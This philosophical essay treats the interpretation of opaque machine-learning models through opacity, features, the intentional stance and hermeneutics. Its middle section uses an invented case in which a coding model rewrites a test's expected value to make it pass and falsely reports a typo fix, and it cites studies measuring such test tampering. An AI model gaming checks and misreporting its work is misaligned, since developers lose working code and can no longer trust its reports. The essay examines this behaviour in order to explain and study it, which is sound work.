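# Interpreting opaque machine-learning systems: hermeneutics, the intentional stance, and whether a learned model has content to decode

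## What makes a learned model opaque, and what ways of explaining it are there?

Machine-learning systems write software, diagnose skin cancer from photographs and predict how proteins fold, but the people who build them often cannot explain why a particular input led to a particular output. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure set, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Most large learned models are opaque, meaning that their users do not know all the relevant steps between input and output. Some researchers explain such a model by its internal causes, and others by regularities in its behaviour. Still others ascribe beliefs and desires to it, or borrow methods from the interpretation of texts. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how these explanations are related, and about whether a learned model contains any meaning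 to interpret.

### How a neural network works

Most of the models in dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a neuron receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.5, the neuron would pass on 2.5.

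Each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next, until the last layer produces the prediction. A typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024). After training, the weights stay the same, but the internal activity, meaning the numbers that the neurons produce, changes from one input to the next.

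All this arithmetic adds up to one big function, which Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Training is a search for a good $\theta$. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error with a number $L$ (the loss), works out for every weight which small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

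$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla L$ collects the effect of each weight on the loss, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The procedure repeats this update many times.

A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two main stages of training in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, the developers teach it to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. A coding model is a language model with access to tools, so some of the text it produces works as commands that open and edit files and run programs.

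### Why the weights do not explain the model

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Humphreys thought simulations are opaque because they run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group could in practice follow them.

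*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes an earlier wording of his, from 2004, which attributes opacity to steps that are not "open to direct inspection and verification". This suggests that opacity is a lack of access, but the developers of a neural network usually have access. They can print every weight, and every number that every neuron produced on a given run. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accordingly grants that these networks are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense.

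This access does not help much, because the later definition concerns the *relevant* elements. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests counting an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. A printout of a trillion weights lets someone recompute the output, but it does not show which weights mattered, or what would have had to be different for the output to change. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Explaining a neural network's output may likewise require finding a pattern spread over many neurons. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, locate the difficulty in mapping the activity of the neurons onto anything recognisable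 in the data, which even scientists who know all the parameters cannot easily do.

Size is a large part of what makes a learned model opaque. Newton's law of gravity also has the form $f_\theta(x)$, with a single constant to fit, and Gambhir and colleagues hold that learned models differ from classical ones only in size. But learned models also differ in where the solution came from. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes several levels at which a computing system can be transparent, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies two of them to trained networks. Nobody can state the high-level rules the network follows (the algorithmic level), so nobody can tell how the weights carry those rules out (the structural level). With ordinary software, a programmer chose the rules first and can at least look them up.

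Knowing how training works is not enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, the training procedure is well understood, and students in a first course often program it themselves. Yet *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the learning process itself as opaque, even to someone with full access to the learning mechanism. The two claims are compatible because someone can know the update rule without knowing why applying it to particular data produced a network that behaves in a particular way.

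Opacity is relative to an agent, so it can also decrease. Zednik takes "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity to mean impossible given limited time, money and computing power, limits that better techniques of analysis can ease. He also allows the relevant elements to be physical structures, mathematical states or even reasons, and different people will want different ones.

### Features, probes, vehicles and contents

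Researchers who search a network for the elements that matter usually look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity that they treat as a unit and usually label, for example as "curve" or "dog head". The pattern may be the activity of one neuron, but in large models it is more often a *direction*, a fixed combination of activity across many neurons that can vary in strength.

A researcher can test whether a network's internal activity carries information about some property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from that activity. A probe on a coding model might predict whether the last test run failed. If the probe predicts well, the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher needs to intervene by changing an internal state and observing how the output changes. One common intervention, steering, adds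 a direction to the activity, or subtracts it, while the model runs.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which interpretability researchers confusingly use "feature" both for something inside the network (a curve detector) and for something in the picture (the curve). Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what that state is about, or what it represents as being the case. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles whose content is the shape of the land. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction because it separates research into what a model represents from research into which parts of it do the representing. A researcher could locate a pattern exactly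 and still be unsure whether its content is *dog* or *fluffy thing*.

### The edited test

An invented case shows how the kinds of explanation differ. A developer gives a coding model a program that adds up invoices, along with a test that runs the program on a sample invoice and checks for the correct total, 1,204.50. The program returns 1,204.49. The developer writes, "The invoice program fails its test. Please repair it." The model changes the program's rounding three times, and the test fails each time. Then the model opens the test file, changes the expected total to 1,204.49, and runs the test again, which now passes. The model reports that the test contained a typo and that everything now works, although the program's total is still a cent too low.

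A **mechanistic** explanation describes the parts of a system, their operations and their causal organisation. To explain why the model edited the test, it would identify the internal states that caused the edit. Perhaps a feature grew stronger with each failure, and its activity made the model more likely to edit the test file.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, had three models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of them about cheating. They took the difference in average internal activity between the stories where tasks went badly and those where they went well as a direction, then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, activity along this direction increased over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, but barely changed in runs without tampering. Subtracting the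 direction cut cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%, and adding it on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

This is good evidence of a contributing cause, but it is far from establishing a full mechanism. The effective doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise, and 73% of the runs that never cheated reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. In a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the direction did not separate cheating runs from honest failures.

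A **behavioural** explanation describes regularities between a model's inputs, conditions and outputs, without reference to its internals. It would treat the invoice edit as an instance of a pattern, stating how often models of this kind edit tests and under what conditions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured such patterns by altering the tests in standard coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated 76% of the time. On a different set, a stricter instruction to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

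These numbers may be all the explanation someone needs to decide how to word an instruction, but they do not show what inside the model makes the wording matter. The two approaches overlap, though, since a steering experiment also measures its effect in behaviour, and Williams and colleagues argue that careful behavioural studies should guide the search for mechanisms.

Most people would first give an **intentional** explanation, that the model wanted the test to pass and believed that changing the expected total would make it pass. This explanation takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a proposition, and the attitude matters as much as the proposition. Wanting the test to pass leads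 to an edit, but believing that it already passes does not.

The model in the invoice case may instead have believed its own report, taken the 50 for a typo and wanted to correct it. The two ascriptions lead to different predictions if the developer locks the test file. A model that wants a pass by any means should look for another trick, such as a line in the program that returns 1,204.50 for the sample invoice and nothing else, while one that sincerely suspects a typo should tell the developer. When Zhong and colleagues made test files read-only, tricks like that line persisted, which fits a desire to pass by any means for those models, at least some of the time.

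Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpreting texts, actions and other things that people take to have meaning. A **hermeneutic** explanation interprets the edit as a move in this exchange, in light of its context. That context includes the instruction, where "repair it" could grammatically refer to the test, although hardly any developer would mean that. It also includes the transcript, where the typo turns up only after three failures, which makes it look like an excuse. The model's training is relevant too. Anthropic suggests that where developers have not specified how the assistant should behave, the model may fall back on patterns of human behaviour from its pretraining text. Human programmers do correct typos in tests, and they sometimes call a convenient change a correction.

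Researchers also rely on readings of this kind when they interpret experiments. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered a third model, Gemma-4-31B, on a business task where cheating meant opening a competitor's file, and the steering had no effect. They suggest that the instructions left it unclear whether opening the file was forbidden, and that the steering direction drives only cheating the model treats as cheating. This single null result could have other causes, but to propose this explanation, they had to read the instructions and the model's reasoning and decide what kind of act opening the file was.

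### Content, belief and two ways of lacking an answer

Suppose researchers find the feature that grows with each failed run of the invoice test and label it "task going badly". They may have discovered what the feature is about, or they may have given a meaning to a pattern that only goes along with failures and affects edits. This is the question of whether there is content to find. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* argues that studying the weights more closely will not answer it directly, because opacity prevents a direct check of whether the parts of a network relate to anything outside it. The answer has to come from theory or experiment.

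The other large question is when it is justified to explain a system's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. This question is separate because a network could have a feature that represents curves without believing anything. On some views, a system can also have beliefs even if no single internal state carries the content of any one of them.

Evidence can fail to decide between rival accounts because of underdetermination or indeterminacy, which are easy to confuse. In underdetermination, the available evidence fits several accounts, but one may still be true, even if nobody runs the experiment that would show which. For example, the transcript of the invoice run fits both the claim that the model wanted the test to pass and the claim that it suspected a typo, and locking the test file might tell them apart. In indeterminacy, no fact makes one account the true one. Suppose researchers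 had every weight and a record of what the model would do in every possible situation, and "it wanted the test to pass" and "it wanted to report success" fitted all of it equally well. Someone who takes desires to be inner states, over and above any pattern in behaviour, could insist that one of the two is still correct. An interpretationist, who holds that having beliefs and desires just is being well interpreted as having them, would say that no fact makes one correct rather than the other.

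Both labels apply only to accounts that conflict, such as "it knew the total was right" and "it took the total for a typo" in the case of the invoice model. Different accounts can also be compatible. Some tools for splitting a network's activity into features yield a few coarse features or many fine ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they have yet to find the true division. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be exactly one, since biologists describe a neuron's firing and the opening of its ion channels without having to choose between them. Similarly, "a failure feature caused the edit" and "the model wanted the test to pass" could both be true of the invoice model.

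## Is interpreting something different from explaining it scientifically?

In the invoice case, the model's talk of a typo looked like an excuse because it came only after three failed repairs. To judge that, a reader has to use one part of the transcript to make sense of another, as with a letter or a poem. Physicists do not obviously do anything like this when they study falling stones. Some philosophers conclude that interpreting and scientific explaining differ in kind. Others think interpreters test hypotheses just as physicists do. A more recent proposal treats interpreting as something people do to a scientific explanation they already have but cannot follow.

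### The case for a difference in kind

General textbooks of interpretation go back to the seventeenth century, but the modern debate usually starts with the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834). He gave the interpreter two jobs. Grammatical interpretation works out what the words could mean in the language the author shared with the first readers. Psychological interpretation works out what this particular author was doing with them. Interpreting the developer's "Please repair it" takes both, since the grammar leaves open what "it" refers to.

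As Mantzavinos recounts in *Hermeneutics*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, Schleiermacher also adopted the philologist Friedrich Ast's 1808 principle that we understand the whole of a text through its parts and each part through the whole. This mutual dependence is called the hermeneutic circle.

Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) argued that interpretation sets the humanities apart from the natural sciences. He held that human actions have meaning, which makes them categorically different from natural events. Natural scientists explain events (*Erklären*), while the humanities need their own method, understanding (*Verstehen*). John Stuart Mill had taken the opposite view in 1843, arguing that actions are continuous with the rest of nature and that researchers can look for laws that govern them in the same way.

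Dilthey's argument depends on the premise that a method has to suit its object, which is plausible but not sufficient. Geologists and immunologists study very different things with very different instruments, and both still test hypotheses against evidence. To show that the humanities cannot do the same, someone has to identify the feature of meaning that prevents it.

Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1960), as quoted in Mantzavinos's *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, describes a reader who starts with expectations, projects a meaning for the whole text as soon as some part makes sense, and revises that projection while reading on. The expectations change, but the reader always has some. A developer who has seen many programmers fudge a test will read the invoice transcript differently from one who has seen many badly written tests.

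Charles Taylor used the hermeneutic circle to make an argument about evidence. Suppose two readers disagree about a passage. Each can point to other passages, but those need interpreting too, so the grounds for a reading "can only be other readings". Interpretivists say the same about societies, arguing that nobody can understand one part of a political process without some grasp of the whole, or the whole without the parts. If Taylor is right, someone who takes the typo report for an excuse can't offer a doubter evidence free of all interpretation, as one might think a physicist could by pointing to a dial.

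### What kind of circle is it?

Mantzavinos asks whether the hermeneutic circle is a logical circle, which would normally be a fault in an argument. A circular argument uses its conclusion as a premise, and a circular definition uses the term it is meant to define. A reader who goes back and forth between a sentence and its chapter does neither, and may revise their first guess about the chapter along the way.

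Martin Heidegger, Gadamer's teacher, placed the hermeneutic circle in the structure of human existence. Mantzavinos thinks such claims may work as poetic descriptions of human nature, but he finds no argument in them. He also criticizes Gadamer for calling the circle part of the "ontological structure of understanding" in one place and a "logical metaphor" in another.

Mantzavinos's own answer is that the hermeneutic circle is an empirical process that psychologists already study. Fluent readers understand most sentences automatically. In the Stroop effect, people asked to name the colour of the ink tend to read out the printed word instead, because they cannot easily stop themselves from reading. When automatic reading fails, readers attend to the text deliberately and start to form hypotheses. The psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked readers' eye movements and found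 that the eyes rest longer on an unfamiliar word, and again at the end of the phrase that contains it, where readers fit the word into the rest. Mantzavinos adds that his case would hold even if such findings turned out to be wrong, because the claims would still be empirical.

This is convincing about where readings come from. But Mantzavinos says the puzzle of whole and parts arises when readers *formulate* a hypothesis. Taylor's argument was about what they can cite to support it, and eye movements don't show which of two readings is right.

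The German philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller has a better reply to Taylor. He thought that "the hermeneutic circle" covers six dilemmas, and that the most important ones arise in every discipline. He compared research on a love poem by the medieval poet Walther von der Vogelweide with research on the quasar 3C 273. In both cases, researchers who want to test a hypothesis need to separate the facts from their background knowledge, which is hard. Astronomers could not explain the lines in the quasar's spectrum until they read them as hydrogen lines shifted far towards the red, so a physicist's instrument readings need interpretation too. Stegmüller's solution for both fields is that the experts debate what to count as fact for the hypothesis at hand, and continue once they agree.

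So the hermeneutic circle, seen as a problem of evidence, is real, but it does not separate the humanities from the sciences. David-Hillel Ruben, commenting on Mantzavinos in the same volume, offers a modest version that most people could accept, in which we can explain one social fact adequately by another and correct the explanation later, when we have a view of the whole. He compares this to John Rawls's method in ethics, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

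### The stranger in *Peer Gynt*

In a 1979 paper, the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal went further, arguing that the hermeneutic method is the hypothetico-deductive method applied to meaningful material such as texts, works of art and actions. In this method, a researcher forms a hypothesis, uses background assumptions to deduce consequences from it, and checks those consequences against experience.

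Føllesdal's example comes from the fifth act of Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*. Peer is sailing home to Norway in a storm when a stranger appears next to him on deck, has an unsettling conversation with him and vanishes. The ship sinks, and as Peer clings to an upturned boat, the stranger returns to continue the conversation. Lagger's critical essay on Føllesdal, *Operiert die Hermeneutik des 19. Jahrhunderts tatsächlich hypothetisch-deduktiv?*, lists the five readings that Føllesdal took from the critics: the stranger is fear, death, Ibsen himself, the devil or Lord Byron.

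Føllesdal treats each of these readings as a hypothesis. If a reading is right, we should find certain things in the play, and perhaps in Ibsen's life and tastes, and not others. Choosing between the readings is hard because nearly every one has a line that supports it. The stranger asks Peer for his corpse, which fits the reading of him as death, and possibly as the devil. He asks whether Peer has ever felt real dread, which fits the reading of him as fear. He also assures Peer that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act, a joke that comes most naturally from the playwright.

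For this reason, Føllesdal prefers specific evidence, meaning evidence that fits one hypothesis and not its rivals, and evidence that adds up to a coherent picture, over a simple count of supporting passages. He also considers passages elsewhere in the play that count against a reading. Critics rely on theories about literature and style to decide what follows from a reading, and Føllesdal wants them to state and test those theories too. Even so, he thinks several readings of the stranger remain equally plausible, and that Ibsen may have meant to leave the matter open. If Ibsen did, the stranger's identity is indeterminate, because there is no fact about who the stranger is. If Ibsen had someone in mind but never wrote it down, the readings are only underdetermined.

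Føllesdal does allow for differences between the fields, including the amount of data. Scientists can always make new observations of nature, while a play has a fixed number of lines. When two readings fit all of them, as Lagger reports, Føllesdal has the critic compare how simple, complete and specific the readings are. This handicap comes from the material, not from the logic of testing. It is also smaller for a trained model than for a play. The invoice transcript is also fixed, but researchers can run the model again with the test file locked.

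Another difference is that interpreters assume some rationality in the people they interpret, while astronomers need no such assumption to study a quasar. If all interpretation required this assumption and no evidence could overturn it, Dilthey would be right to separate interpretation from scientific explanation. But older writers on hermeneutics treated it as a presumption, which evidence could overturn. In 1757, Georg Friedrich Meier told interpreters to prefer the meaning that best agrees with the perfection of whoever produced the sign, "until the opposite is shown". Mantzavinos agrees with Meier, and argues that such principles look indispensable because they have worked so often. That seems right for ordinary cases, where people do give up on a charitable reading when enough of the text makes no sense. It is less clear that anyone could drop the presumption entirely and still be interpreting,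 and Mantzavinos grants that philosophers still dispute how much rationality interpreters must assume.

### Objections to the one-method view

One objection is that evidence can support irrelevant claims. If the request for a corpse confirms that the stranger is death, it equally confirms the hypothesis that the stranger is death and Ibsen disliked herring, since the longer hypothesis has the same consequence. The philosopher Oliver Scholz calls this the relevance problem, and suggests that critics should instead accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos doubts that people agree on what makes an explanation the best one, and relies on critical discussion among interpreters to eliminate bad hypotheses. The problem is serious, but it comes from the general theory of confirmation. A physicist can add an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis just as easily, so the problem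 gives no reason to think that interpretation is special.

Folde (2016), in *Interpretation and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method*, collects objections specific to literature: critics also justify readings in other ways, some interpretations cannot be confirmed even in principle, and the method alone does not decide between rival interpretations. Folde thinks Føllesdal's view survives these objections only in a much weaker form, which says that the justification of *empirical* hypotheses in *argumentative* interpretations can be reconstructed as following, *among other things*, the hypothetico-deductive method. This weaker thesis is tenable but covers only a small part of what critics do, so it does not show that literary interpretation is respectable science, as the strong thesis would have if it were true.

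*The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* makes a related complaint against the critic E. D. Hirsch, who also thought that the hypothetico-deductive process underlies all thinking that aims at knowledge. It objects that this view takes too narrow an idea of rigour from the laboratory, and accuses Hirsch of confusing rigour with exactness. But Hirsch also distinguished a text's meaning from its significance, which is its relation to some person or situation, and this somewhat weakens the argument from Folde's untestable readings. When Matthew Arnold publicly attacked his own *Empedocles on Etna*, the poem's meaning had not changed, but Arnold had, and so had its significance for him. Some readings that no evidence could confirm may likewise be claims about significance rather than hypotheses about what the text means.

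Folde's dilemma is a good argument against using Føllesdal to establish that literary studies is a science. But it does not restore Dilthey's difference in kind between interpretation and scientific explanation, because even the weak thesis says that people test some hypotheses about meaning in the ordinary scientific way. One such hypothesis is "The typo report was an excuse."

Føllesdal's thesis covers how to study meaningful material but also leaves open which material is meaningful, a gap that matters more for trained networks. Føllesdal (1999), in *Hermeneutics and natural science*, reports that meaningful material normally includes speech, writing, actions and "possibly also some animal activities", and Dennett extends interpretation to human-made devices. Someone could rigorously test hypotheses about what a pattern in a network means and still face the objection that the pattern means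 nothing.

### Interpreting as re-explaining

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, start from explanation and leave meaning aside. They hold that every explanation has a thing to be explained (the explanandum), something that explains it (the explanans), and a process that connects the two, such as a deduction. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in clinical use. To explain why it classified a certain image as dense, someone could list all its weights and all the numbers in the image, add the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, and deduce the classification. This satisfies the deductive-nomological model, on which one explains an event by deducing it from facts and at least one law or law-like statement. They argue that three other standard accounts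 of explanation, one statistical and two based on causes or mechanisms, fit the network just as well.

No radiologist could follow that deduction. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the radiologist then lacks understanding, but the explanation still exists. A valid deduction stays valid when someone replaces a simple premise with twenty detailed ones that entail it, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. So complexity never makes a thing less explainable, though it does make the explanation harder to understand, and how hard depends on who is trying. The remedy is interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that its audience understands better.

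They knowingly set a low bar for explanation. They accept that a deduction of why some salt dissolved would still be an explanation, though a much worse one, if it included irrelevant premises about a spell cast on the salt. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, notes that philosophers soon found the deductive-nomological model inadequate as a theory of explanation. And a complete list of weights still does not pick out the *relevant* elements in Humphreys's sense. But the account of interpretation does not depend on this low bar. Whether or not the list counts as an explanation, people still want to turn it into something they can understand, and there are several ways to do that.

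A **partial** interpretation of an explanation explains the same fact differently, for example with a shorter proof from the same premises. A **total** interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the fact to be explained. If an explanation says that a variable *v* matters for the classification, and someone finds out that *v* is radiologically white tissue, they can replace *v* with that phrase throughout to get an explanation about white tissue that a radiologist can use.

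It can also be **global** or **local**. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains only a subset of the same facts. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, $h(x) = |x|$. For positive inputs, the simpler function $f(x) = x$ explains everything the network does. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP do something similar with real networks by building a simple model that holds near one input. In the mammogram case, this might show roughly which pixels made the network call the image dense.

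Finally, an interpretation can be **approximative** or **isomorphic**. An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function $f$ with a more understandable function $g$ whose outputs are close to it, for instance because

$$\int_X \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2 \, dx$$

is small. One common method, distillation, trains a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) to reproduce the network's outputs. A tree can get as close as one likes, but accurate trees of useful networks tend to be very large, so the gain in understanding shrinks as the accuracy grows. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure exactly and changes only the form, as when someone puts an English sentence into French. This can help a great deal, because understanding does not carry over automatically between equivalent statements, and a person may be able to read only one of them.

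On this view, interpreting a network need not involve what its states mean. But the example of *v* does depend on meaning, because the substitution is correct only if *v* stands for white tissue. Erasmus and colleagues would check this by looking at how the system was set up. That works for a quantity that an engineer defined, but not for the directions that researchers find inside a trained network, which no engineer defined. Calling one of them "task going badly" is a hypothesis about meaningful material, if the material is meaningful, and it needs the kind of specific evidence that Føllesdal wanted for the stranger.

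### Can a simplified explanation be true enough?

Most interpretations of networks simplify, so they are partly false. This is especially so for *post-hoc* explanations, in which a separate procedure summarises what a trained model does. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) discusses a dilemma from Beisbart and Räz: a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, but a simpler one has to contain some falsehood. If only true statements can explain, post-hoc methods are unlikely to explain complex models.

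Oh replaces the demand for complete truth with *bounded factivity*, or "truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications". For example, suppose a model computes $f(x) = x^2$, and someone explains its outputs near 3 with the straight line $g(x) = 6x - 9$. At 3.1 the model returns 9.61 and the line gives 9.6, but at 10 the model returns 100 and the line gives 51. The line is wrong everywhere except at 3, but its error is exactly $(x-3)^2$, so it is off by at most 0.01 for inputs within 0.1 of 3. It is reasonable to rely on a false explanation when its error has a known limit, and scientists routinely rely on idealised models.

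Hardly anyone knows the limits for a real network. Oh reports a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods for scoring the importance of inputs, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Other theorists have shown that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Critics quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) call such explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only "ersatz" understanding. Oh answers that methods designed for a specific task do better than general-purpose ones, and that scientists can check what the methods suggest.

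Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on stained sections of human pancreas and then used post-hoc methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually consider central to the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The team then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells lie significantly closer to the islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) in patients with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass.

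This is a good argument for using post-hoc methods in biology, but a weaker defence of the explanations themselves. The finding about fat cells rests on the measurement of the tissue, which would have come out the same if the post-hoc method had been wrong about the model and had pointed to the fat cells by luck. The case shows that these explanations can suggest true hypotheses about the pancreas, but not whether they were true of the model. Oh is fairly clear that the aim is to understand the phenomenon, and gives less attention to understanding models. But for someone who wants to know why a model edited a test, the model *is* the phenomenon, and there is nothing like the tissue to measure separately. Oh also excludes generative models, which include language models, and concedes that the paper gives no measurable criteria for when the bounds are good enough. Without such criteria, calling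 an explanation "bounded" does not yet distinguish using the line $6x - 9$ near 3 from using it at 10.

In an earlier version of the paper, Oh relies on a comparison with human experts. We accept their judgement even though studies suggest that they often reconstruct their explanations after the fact and attend to different things from the ones they report. But the comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. People can reasonably trust a good chess player's moves without believing the player's explanation of them, and the dispute about post-hoc methods is about the explanation.

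One objection would remain even if the bounds were known. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods approximate a system's outputs without explaining how it reasons. The toy model might multiply $x$ by itself, or it might look up the answer in a long table of squares. Near 3, the line $6x - 9$ approximates both with the same error. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting the next output. To find out which method the model uses, a researcher has to inspect the model's internals or interfere with them, for example by changing one entry in the suspected table and checking whether only one answer changes.

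## Can a trained model be interpreted as texts and tools are?

Researchers who label a direction in a network "task going badly" are assigning a role to something that nobody designed. Archaeologists have a similar problem when they dig up a device with no record of what it was for. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that they solve it in the same way as people who read a poem, work out what a friend wants, or ask why a bird lays four eggs. All of them assume that what they are interpreting makes sense or works well, and look for the interpretation on which it does.

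Even reading two words requires an assumption of this kind. If someone prints "THE CAT" with the same ambiguous shape in the middle of both words, English readers see an H in the first and an A in the second because they expect a message.

### What would it be good at?

Dennett uses the term "artefact hermeneutics" for working out what a made thing is for by asking what it would do well. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, a complex set of bronze gears from ancient Greece that was found in a shipwreck in 1900. Calculations of how its wheels turned showed that it would have represented the motions of the planets accurately by the knowledge of the time. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, rather than a clock or the machinery inside a moving statue, because it would have worked well as an orrery.

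The same reasoning can rule a purpose out. The builders of Gothic cathedrals used an extendable device called a cerce when building vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. A later historian, John Fitchen, objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template. The missing irregularities are an ordinary failed prediction, but in his objection about strength Fitchen assumes that the builders would not have relied on a tool poorly suited to its purpose.

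Biologists who ask why a bird lays four eggs make this assumption about evolution. They ask what would make five eggs too many and three too few, and then look at food, energy and the chicks' chances of survival. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that a biologist can always invent a story about why a trait is useful. Dennett agrees that a plausible story proves nothing, but answers that these stories have other consequences that biologists can check. He thinks biologists learn most when a prediction fails, since the animal may then face a more complicated problem than they thought. This is a fair answer as long as biologists sometimes conclude that a trait serves no purpose, because no evidence can count against them if they respond to every failure by imagining a subtler problem.

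### Why the maker doesn't get the last word

When we can't tell what an instruction in a manual means, we ask the people who wrote it, and this usually works. Dennett accepts this practice but denies that makers have any special authority over what their products mean or are for. He calls the inventor "just another user". Someone can set out to build a new kind of alarm clock and end up with a paperweight. Uses also change. Old irons now make better bookends than irons, and a computer can serve as a word processor whether or not Turing and von Neumann would have approved. A written label doesn't settle what a product is for either. If the faded label on a bottle could read "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", it is wise to find out what the liquid does before drinking it.

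Dennett's robot, whose internal states represent its purposes, is the case closest to a trained model. If it does something ambiguous, its users can first ask what it *ought* to have meant, given what they use it for. If that doesn't help, they can ask its designers. But the designers may have lost the blueprints, or the robot may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they did not foresee and can't decipher. Someone who studies the robot in its present environment may then interpret its states better than the designers can.

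The internal states of a trained model never had a blueprint, so a feature of the model is more like an eagle's wing than a part of a robot. Natural selection preserved the wing because it helped eagles survive, although nobody had that reason in mind. Similarly, training can strengthen a pattern because it improves predictions, even if no engineer thought of it. A developer who says what a feature is for is making an informed guess, which other people can check.

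Asking what a feature would be good for is therefore a sensible start. Researchers have an advantage over archaeologists because they can remove the feature and measure how much worse the model predicts. But the assumption of good design is weak for any single part of a network, because training's many small updates are not guaranteed to produce the best arrangement or remove parts that do nothing. Biologists have found that evolution, too, often establishes traits that do an organism no good, as Dennett acknowledges.

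Dennett also concludes, more strongly, that there need be no single right answer to what a thing is for, and so none to what it means. His examples don't quite support this. An old iron was made for pressing clothes and now holds up books. Both statements are true, but they answer different questions. In a network, we can ask why training preserved a feature, what the feature does in the model now, and what researchers could use it for. Each question may have a definite answer. People who seem to disagree about a feature may be answering different questions, in which case their answers don't conflict and don't show indeterminacy.

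### Are makers' intentions dispensable?

The philosophers Vaesen and van Amerongen argued in 2008 that interpreters cannot do without makers' intentions. León and Lawler (2019) set out this argument in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett* in order to reply to it. The argument draws partly on psychology. In an experiment by Deborah Kelemen, participants heard about a device that someone had built to stretch clothes shrunk in the wash. The inventor gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants still said that the device was for stretching clothes.

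Other experiments seem to favour Dennett. People won't call a stick with nylon strips a mop just because its inventor meant it to be one, since nylon doesn't soak up water. They also tend to accept a new use once many people have adopted it. But Vaesen and van Amerongen point out that even the psychologists who ran these studies count the original intention as one important factor among several.

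León and Lawler's other main example comes from archaeology. Some jars found near Baghdad, which they date to the second century BC, have all the parts needed to work as electric batteries, but archaeologists agree that nobody used them that way. Some of the suggested uses required components that were missing, and for others, chemical analysis showed that the expected reaction had never taken place. The jars probably held scrolls. So an object's being well suited to a use is not enough to show that anyone used it that way.

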